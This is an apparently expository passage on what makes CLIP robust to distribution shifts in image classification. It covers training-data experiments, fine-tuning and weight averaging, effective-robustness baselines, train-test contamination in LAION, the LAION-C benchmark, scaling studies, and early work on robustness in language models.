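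They trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures with captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and another as an ordinary classifier with labels. Since the pictures were the same, any difference in robustness would have to come from the training method. Both models followed roughly the same line on most of the natural shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

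The caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet. Lines for different training data converge near chance, so differences in robustness are harder to see at low accuracy. Fang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet, with captions that read "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It reached 76.6% and behaved like an ordinary classifier, but such captions contain no more information than a label.

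The next experiment removed the captions from a dataset that does make CLIP robust. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class, discarded the text and trained the network further on these pictures as an ordinary classifier.

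This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, so a network can gain CLIP's robustness without a language model. The labels still came from the captions, however, and Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps indirectly, by making it easy to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

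The ImageNet-Captions experiment rules out the contrastive loss as a cause, which the YFCC experiment could not do because SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss. In the ImageNet-Captions experiment, a network trained with CLIP's own contrastive loss was no more robust than the classifier. Several other networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar methods also had little or no effective robustness.

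Fang and colleagues varied the wording of the captions in more than a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's phrasings, bare class names, synonyms, and class names surrounded by random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

That left the training images as the main cause. Models trained on YFCC were consistently above the ImageNet line, whether or not they used captions. The choice of training images also explains CLIP's poor result on MNIST, a simple test of recognizing handwritten digits. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to a lack of such images in the training data.

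Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters that CLIP was never trained on ImageNet. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, they used a ResNet pretrained on Google's JFT collection and matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand, so that the network could classify ImageNet pictures without further training. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 equalled CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. The researchers concluded that zero-shot use plays a significant part in robustness. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' account, because a zero-shot model's training distribution does not include the task's own dataset.

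### Which pictures help

Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they compared only ImageNet and YFCC, which differ in many ways besides diversity. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources: YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million image-text pairs.

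No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while those trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. Models trained on all six sources fell on almost the same line on ImageNetV2.

Models trained on a mix of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million pictures each from YFCC and LAION fell between the lines for the separate sources, and using all 30 million pictures left it on the same intermediate line. Adding pictures from a less suitable source can therefore reduce robustness on a given test.

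Nguyen and colleagues derived this result in a simplified model with two classes and a linear classifier. Let $\theta$ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the directions that separate them in the ordinary and shifted test sets. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. Then, for large datasets,

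$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1).$$

The cosines measure how similar the training data is to each test. The number of training pictures and the training method cancel out, so only the source of the data changes the slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\rho_1=\rho_2$ and that a source has a similarity of 0.8 to ImageNet and 0.4 to sketches. The slope is then 0.5, so a model with 84% accuracy on ImageNet will score 69% on sketches. Mixing two sources averages their directions, which gives a slope between their two slopes.

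In the same model, filtering a source with a more robust classifier improves the slope. This may help explain why LAION works well. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard web pictures that did not match their captions, so models trained on LAION may have gained some of CLIP's robustness through this filtering. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this on unfiltered web pictures.

### What fine-tuning does

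Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on data for a particular task, usually makes the model more accurate on that task. OpenAI's researchers found that it gave CLIP almost no gain on other test sets. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. The only large gain among the seven was 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

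OpenAI compared ordinary ImageNet networks to a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP with a new final layer trained on 16 labelled pictures per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after each pass through the fine-tuning data. In networks pretrained on JFT, it rose to a peak and then declined as training on ImageNet continued. It disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 kept rising during the decline, but no faster than the line predicts. Networks trained from scratch never had a comparable peak in effective robustness.

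At its peak, the best JFT network correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet pictures that every standard network got wrong, or about a tenth of them. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8% of them. These models therefore fail on different pictures from standard networks, which contradicts the assumption that a single level of skill describes every network.

Larger networks had higher peaks, and so did networks pretrained on more of JFT, up to a point. The number of pretraining images may therefore matter more than Fang and colleagues allowed, at least when those images differ from the ones in the final task.

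Andreassen and colleagues could not preserve the peak in effective robustness. They tried mixing some ImageNet pictures into the training data while fine-tuning an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher. Keeping the original class list also failed, as did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had more success with a simpler method. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for the same weights after fine-tuning, the new model uses

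$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$, a plain average. The table gives their results for OpenAI's best-performing CLIP model, with ImageNet's class names used throughout.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
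| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning every layer raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifts. The averaged model was more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on all five shifts. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifts was 9.9 points, compared with 17.6 for the fine-tuned model and 3.2 for the zero-shot one, so averaging reversed about half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

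It is surprising that averaging works, because the average of two networks that started from different random weights is usually no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. Wortsman and colleagues also studied the simpler case of fine-tuning only the final layer. They found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model more confident under most of the shifts, so the averaged model tends to follow whichever of the two is more reliable on the images being classified.

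The damage from ordinary fine-tuning also depends on training settings, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing them. Two learning rates, which set the size of each training step, gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under the distribution shifts differed by as much as eight points.

Fine-tuning more layers can improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on one style and tested them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles was lowest (61%) when only the final layer was trained and highest (73%) when all layers were trained. These are raw accuracies, so they don't show whether effective robustness rose or fell.

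### Changing the reference test

All these studies measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, even for models not trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, examined the effect of measuring it on a different dataset. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC on their ImageNetV2 accuracy. They also built a test set from YFCC by matching captions to class names.

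With ImageNet as the reference, most YFCC models were above the line for ImageNet models and so appeared more robust. With the YFCC test as the reference, most ImageNet models were above the line for YFCC models. A model does relatively badly on a reference test unlike its training data, so the line predicts lower accuracy for it under the shift. The model can then beat that prediction without handling shifts especially well.

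Nguyen and colleagues' formula has the same consequence. In the invented example, suppose the source's similarity to sketches stays at 0.4 while its similarity to ImageNet drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A model with 84% accuracy on ImageNet is now expected to score 79% on sketches instead of 69%, although its training data is no closer to sketches than before.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict accuracy under the shift from two reference tests, one for each kind of training data. If a model's accuracies on them are $x$ and $y$, the baseline is

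$$\text{logit}\big(\beta(x,y)\big)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b,$$

where $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the distance from the baseline,

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f),\text{acc}_2(f)\big).$$

The plane was fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on a collection of web images, and on mixtures of the two. Most of the CLIP models' apparent advantage disappeared when accuracy on the second reference test was also taken into account.

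| Shifted test | YFCC models, ImageNet as reference | YFCC models, two references | LAION models, ImageNet as reference | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.7 | −0.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +3.4 | +1.1 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +1.9 | +0.9 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | +3.3 | +1.3 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Average | +2.6 | +0.8 | +6.0 | 0.0 |

These averages are less striking than they look, because the CLIP models were among those used to fit the plane and they do well on the second reference, so the fit can easily account for their advantage. The quality of the fit is better evidence. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, while the two references together explained 98%.

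Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded models that had not been used in the fitting. For public CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, so some of the advantage on renditions remained. Weight-averaged models with LAION pretraining kept an average of 4.7 points, but Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of such a model.

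The same correction worked on models trained without captions. On a re-collected CIFAR-10 test, networks trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust than expected when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second reference. The problem therefore comes from comparing models with different training data and is not specific to CLIP.

The method needs a reference test for each model's training data. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot build one for the original CLIP because its 400 million training pictures are private, so they cannot use the method to recalculate the 75% figure. Using a web collection as a reference is also questionable. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on a LAION test already reflects some skill with drawings, and controlling for it hides part of what ImageNet-R should measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the reference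 tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted tests, and acknowledge that the shifted tests may be more familiar to web-trained models.

CLIP's high accuracy on the shifted tests is not in dispute. The claim that its training gives a model a general ability to withstand shifts is less well supported, because CLIP's distance above the ImageNet line depends on how its training pictures relate to both tests. Much of that distance disappears with a reference closer to those pictures.

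In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) acknowledged Shi and colleagues' result but kept ImageNet as the reference because the differences between models are clear there, and they looked for a corresponding difference inside the networks. In most of the 16 zero-shot CLIP models they examined, a few of the numbers in the image encoder's output were far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 when the numbers follow a bell curve and much higher when a few are extreme. Kurtosis was high in most of the robust models and fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet. It was near 3 in ordinary ImageNet networks and in the models trained on ImageNet-Captions. Apart from a few zero-shot models, all the models without these extreme values had trained on ImageNet pictures, so the values may be a sign of web training and not of robustness itself.

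## 2023–2026: Whether web-trained models had already seen the tests

Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, but not to any particular property of them. Training on web images might have made CLIP robust to distribution shifts in general, or those images might have included the kinds of image that the tests contain.

The second possibility has two forms. Sample contamination means that the training data contain near-copies of the test images, such as a cropped version of a test drawing of a lighthouse. Domain contamination means that the training data contain other images of the same kind, such as drawings of cats and trains, which can help a model even if it never trained on a test image. A group in Tübingen, Germany, studied sample contamination in 2023 and domain contamination in 2024, using a public web collection, LAION-400M, in place of OpenAI's private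 one.

### Removing near-copies

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues used a CLIP image encoder to measure how similar pictures were, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar training picture. A clear, typical drawing is both easier to recognise and more likely to have lookalikes on the web, so this gap does not prove that CLIP was recalling the duplicates.

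To test the cause directly, they removed similar pictures from LAION and trained CLIP again. ImageNet's training set also contains pictures somewhat like the test images, so they used it to decide how much similarity to allow. For each test image $t_i$, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture,

$$s_i=\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,z),$$

and removed every LAION picture $x$ for which $s(t_i,x)>s_i$. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch was discarded. They started from about 200 million LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training pictures, so that the pruned collection would be exactly as close to each test image as ImageNet is.

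| Training data | Pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 23.3 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 23.0 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 23.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 22.7 |
| Pruned for six tests at once | 12.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 | 22.2 |

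Pruning for all six tests lowered accuracy by five points on ImageNet-R, six on ImageNet-Sketch and about one on ImageNet-A. The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8% on the sketches, while an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Another of their experiments suggests that the kind of picture still mattered. They kept the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to the six tests, and CLIP trained on these did about as well as CLIP trained on 200 million.

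Mayilvahanan and colleagues credited the scale and diversity of the data, but acknowledged the limits of their test. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they had removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data and left sketches of other animals. They did not remove whole domains because it was unclear where a domain ends, since a tattoo, for instance, might or might not count as a sketch.

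### Removing renditions altogether

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used texture to draw that boundary. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine texture, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither. One of them labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand. When two others relabelled 3,000 of these, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

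They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, accepting a picture as natural or a rendition only at a confidence that had given 98% precision on a validation set. Most pictures did not meet this standard, so the counts are lower bounds. At least 7.9% of LAION's pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. In the collection pruned for six tests in 2023, at least 6.4% of the pictures, or about 12 million, were still renditions, so pruning had left most of them in place.

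The classifiers produced one training set of 57 million natural pictures and another of 16 million renditions. The test sets were also mixed. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The researchers therefore reported accuracy on both the original and cleaned tests.

The table compares CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images. The natural tests include ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, and the rendition tests include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

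| Training pictures | Natural tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) | Cleaned natural tests (%) | Cleaned rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A CLIP model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition tests as the model trained on a random sample. Replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions restored that accuracy, while accuracy on natural pictures barely fell. All four models trained on the same number of pictures, so quantity cannot explain the difference. The researchers did not control for possible differences in the objects the two sets contain, but accuracy on natural pictures stayed nearly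 constant, which suggests that such differences mattered little.

The natural-only model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet networks. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, it was as high as that of CLIP trained on unfiltered LAION. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R but none of its advantage on ImageNet-A, which is consistent with the Instagram network's high score on ImageNet-A.

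Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets, because the loss on renditions was about the same for every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures. This is a plausible extrapolation, but OpenAI's training set is seven times larger than the largest of these.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The 2023 and 2024 measurements do not conflict, although the 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP needs to train on drawings, though not ones that closely resemble the test images. The 2023 experiment removed the drawings closest to the test images from the training data but kept millions of others, from which CLIP could still learn how lines and flat colours represent objects and apply this to new drawings. The 2024 experiment removed nearly all clear examples of renditions, so CLIP had to recognise drawings using what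 it had learned from photographs, and it did so poorly.

On ImageNet-R, CLIP is therefore generalising from some drawings to others, not recalling the test images. This is less impressive than generalising from photographs to drawings. It is no drawback for someone who wants to classify drawings, but it matters to a safety researcher who wants to know how a model will respond to a kind of input missing from its training data.

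Natural pictures help models recognize drawings a little. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to sets of natural pictures, models trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. The researchers also varied the proportions while keeping the total fixed. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural pictures as 1:3 to 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as 1:1 to 3:1, so both ranges include equal shares.

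### New distortions for web-trained models

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with ImageNet-C. Its corruptions were absent from a typical ImageNet network's training data, but the web is full of blurred snapshots and heavily compressed JPEGs. The researchers searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for all four families of corruption. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore no longer be evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

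They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar colour |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, near-vertical strokes |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern |
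| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches cut from other photographs |

As in ImageNet-C, each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied them to 273 ImageNet validation pictures from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, which makes about 131,000 test images. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

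To check that the new pictures were less familiar, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between each benchmark and LAION. It compares the features that a network extracts from two collections of pictures:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same averages and variation have a distance of zero. With a CLIP-trained encoder, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

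This supports their claim but does not prove it. Stronger damage moves the features further whether or not similar damage is common on the web, and some of the new distortions are very strong. Stickers hide 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. The researchers also cite models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that it is less familiar, but stronger damage could also lower accuracy.

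The distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified. Training a large vision transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions raised its accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion from 19.4% to 90.0%, and its average accuracy on Stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%.

ImageNet-C is still useful for ranking models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests put about five of every six pairs of models in the same order. But LAION-C separates the models more clearly. Among nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of LAION-C scores was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other robustness tests.

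### Models against people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person classified 600 pictures, with 2.5 seconds to view each one and 2 more to choose a class. Each person saw only two kinds of distortion, so the best human score for a distortion is the best of about six people. The last column shows the highest model score for each distortion in the researchers' main table. These scores come from different models.

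| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, even though they were taken from the top scorer on each distortion. In 2018, people were still far ahead of networks on distorted pictures. EVA's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the other three, Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, it averaged 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best people.

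These scores are strong evidence that web-trained models do more than recall their training images. The web has few photographs with a brightness checkerboard over them, yet a model pretrained on OpenAI's web pictures classified 98.6% of such test images correctly. Web training alone does not explain the scores, however. A mid-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while a similar one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The LAION-pretrained model divides images into coarser patches, which may account for part of the difference.

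Some of the distortions may be more familiar to models than they seem. Li and colleagues suggest that models do well on Stickers and Geometric Shapes because of masked image modelling, a training method that hides parts of a picture and has the network fill them in. This gives the network extensive training on partly hidden objects, even if its training pictures contained no stickers. Mintun and colleagues had raised the same issue about augmentation and ImageNet-C.

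The models also succeed in different ways from people. At the higher strengths, stickers cover nearly the whole object, and some models apparently classify the picture from the remaining scraps of background. To compare mistakes, the researchers used error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two observers are each right 80% of the time. By chance they would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or 0.375. Values between models and people were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as for older networks, so higher accuracy had not made the models' errors more human.

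The human scores also depend on the conditions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and colleagues at ETH Zurich laid half-transparent geometric patterns over pictures from ten easily distinguished classes and gave six people unlimited time to classify them. The people scored above 93% at every pattern strength. At the highest strength, a mid-sized DINOv2 model scored 86.5%, a CLIP model 69.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 26.2%. People therefore did worse than the best models when the shapes were opaque and time was short, but better when the shapes were transparent and time was unlimited. A general claim that models now match human robustness would need to hold in both cases.

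CLIP still has trouble recognizing familiar objects in unusual surroundings. For *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing can damage the object, so the new backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

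### Model size and training data in 2025

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after an alteration. For ImageNet-R, they used the proportional loss of accuracy from ImageNet-200 instead:

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{200}-\text{acc}_{R}}{\text{acc}_{200}}.$$

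The overall score averages six categories of alteration: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, and objects moved onto artificial backgrounds. Most of the weight is therefore on alterations outside ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

According to the paper's abstract, a tenfold increase in training data lowers the attack success rate by 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 13.4 points. These figures come from two separate fits, each of which ignores the other variable. But larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. Each fit therefore credits one variable with some of the effect of the other. Fitting both together gives

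$$\text{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}})-12.53\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}})+137.67,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in percent, $x_{\text{data}}$ is the number of training images and $x_{\text{model}}$ the number of parameters. The effect of size hardly changes, while most of the effect of data disappears. Going from one million images to one billion lowers the predicted rate by 9.5 points in the data-only fit but by only 1.4 in the joint one.

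The joint fit probably understates the value of data. The 36 models differ in design and training method as well as size, and no equation with two variables can separate all of these factors. The parameter counts are also not fully comparable. The study lists 150 million parameters for a CLIP model and 88 million for a plain vision transformer of the same type, apparently because the CLIP figure includes the text encoder.

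Comparisons within a family of models are more informative. Two CLIP models from the MetaCLIP project had the same architecture, but one was trained on 400 million pictures and the other on 2.5 billion. The attack success rate fell from 27.1% with the smaller dataset to 24.3% with the larger one. That is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the data-only fit. This is a single pair, but the study also found that more data almost always helped when the CLIP architecture stayed the same.

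The choice of training images can matter more than their number. Two other CLIP models of that architecture, each trained on about two billion images but from different sources, had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate of all, 10.3%. DINOv2 is a family of Meta models trained on 142 million carefully selected images without labels or captions. Google's SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images and came close to that rate. Larger DINOv2 models were more robust than smaller ones trained on the same images, which is better evidence for the effect of size than a fit across unrelated models.

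Extra training data helped much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections include some artistic renditions but that noise, blur and weather effects are "typically absent from standard training datasets". This contradicts the premise of LAION-C, that web-scale datasets already contain such effects. Neither group counted the corrupted images in the training data, and finding examples by searching does not show how common they are.

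Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* that CLIP's lead in effective robustness on natural shifts almost disappeared on synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, where its raw accuracy was 11.8 points worse on average. If web training had made CLIP thoroughly familiar with ImageNet-C's corruptions, it should have had a clearer advantage there. The fact that the web contains some blurred pictures is therefore not enough to attribute every good ImageNet-C score to familiarity.

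### Scores then and now

The networks available when the three benchmarks appeared did far worse than later models. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the table gives the share of ordinary accuracy lost, because Zimmerli and colleagues report their results this way or in a close equivalent. Converting ResNet-50's original scores to the same measure makes the old and new results roughly comparable, although the newer ImageNet-C figure covers 19 corruptions instead of 15.

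| Test | Measure | ResNet-50 in the original experiments | Later model | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Accuracy lost, lower is better | 48% | CLIP with EVA-02 image encoder, tested in 2025 | 15% |
| ImageNet-R | Accuracy lost, lower is better | 61% | CLIP with EVA-02 image encoder, tested in 2025 | 6% |
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy, higher is better | 2.2% | CLIP with averaged weights, tested in 2021 | 79.9% |

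The newer CLIP model loses 5% of its correct answers at ImageNet-C's lowest severity but still loses 30% at the highest, where some errors may be unavoidable. ImageNet-R is closer to being solved, but it also has the best-documented domain contamination.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether an Instagram-trained network was robust to renditions or had simply trained on many of them. This question about ImageNet-R also applies to DINOv3, whose 1.689 billion training images came from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of vision models on ultrasound scans. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) reports that the model outperforms specialised models on a broad range of tasks without fine-tuning. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, it is six times the size of DINOv2 and was trained on twelve times as much data. To answer the question for DINOv3,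 researchers would have to count the renditions in its training set or retrain it without them.

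## 2020–2026: The same questions asked of language models

Distribution shifts also occur in text. A model trained on critics' short film reviews may later be used to classify long reviews by ordinary viewers, and a model trained to answer questions about encyclopedia articles may be used on Reddit posts. In 2020, two groups at Berkeley tested how well language models performed under such shifts. Other researchers later tested language models that accept images by corrupting the images, much as ImageNet-C had done for classifiers.

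### Pretrained transformers and older networks

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested thirteen language models on seven datasets. They created each distribution shift by splitting a dataset by topic, source or genre, or by pairing two similar datasets. The shifts are natural because no program altered the text.

| Datasets | Task | What differs between training and test |
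|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | Short reviews by experts, long reviews by the public |
| Yelp | Decide whether a restaurant review is positive | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese food |
| Amazon | Predict a review's rating, from one to five stars | Type of product, such as shoes, baby clothing or music |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | News text, picture captions |
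| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN, Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Telephone calls, letters, face-to-face conversations |

The older models included bag-of-words models, which count words and ignore their order. Others started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how each word is typically used, and trained a small network to combine them. One such network is the LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time. The newer models were transformers pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for each task. They included Google's BERT and three related models: ALBERT; RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data; and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

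The pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy. On sentence similarity, the LSTM's score fell by more than 35% under the shift, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone calls scored 81.4% on other telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The letters may be easier, so these small changes do not prove that genre makes no difference to BERT. The comparison between the LSTM and RoBERTa is better evidence because both models were tested on the same two datasets.

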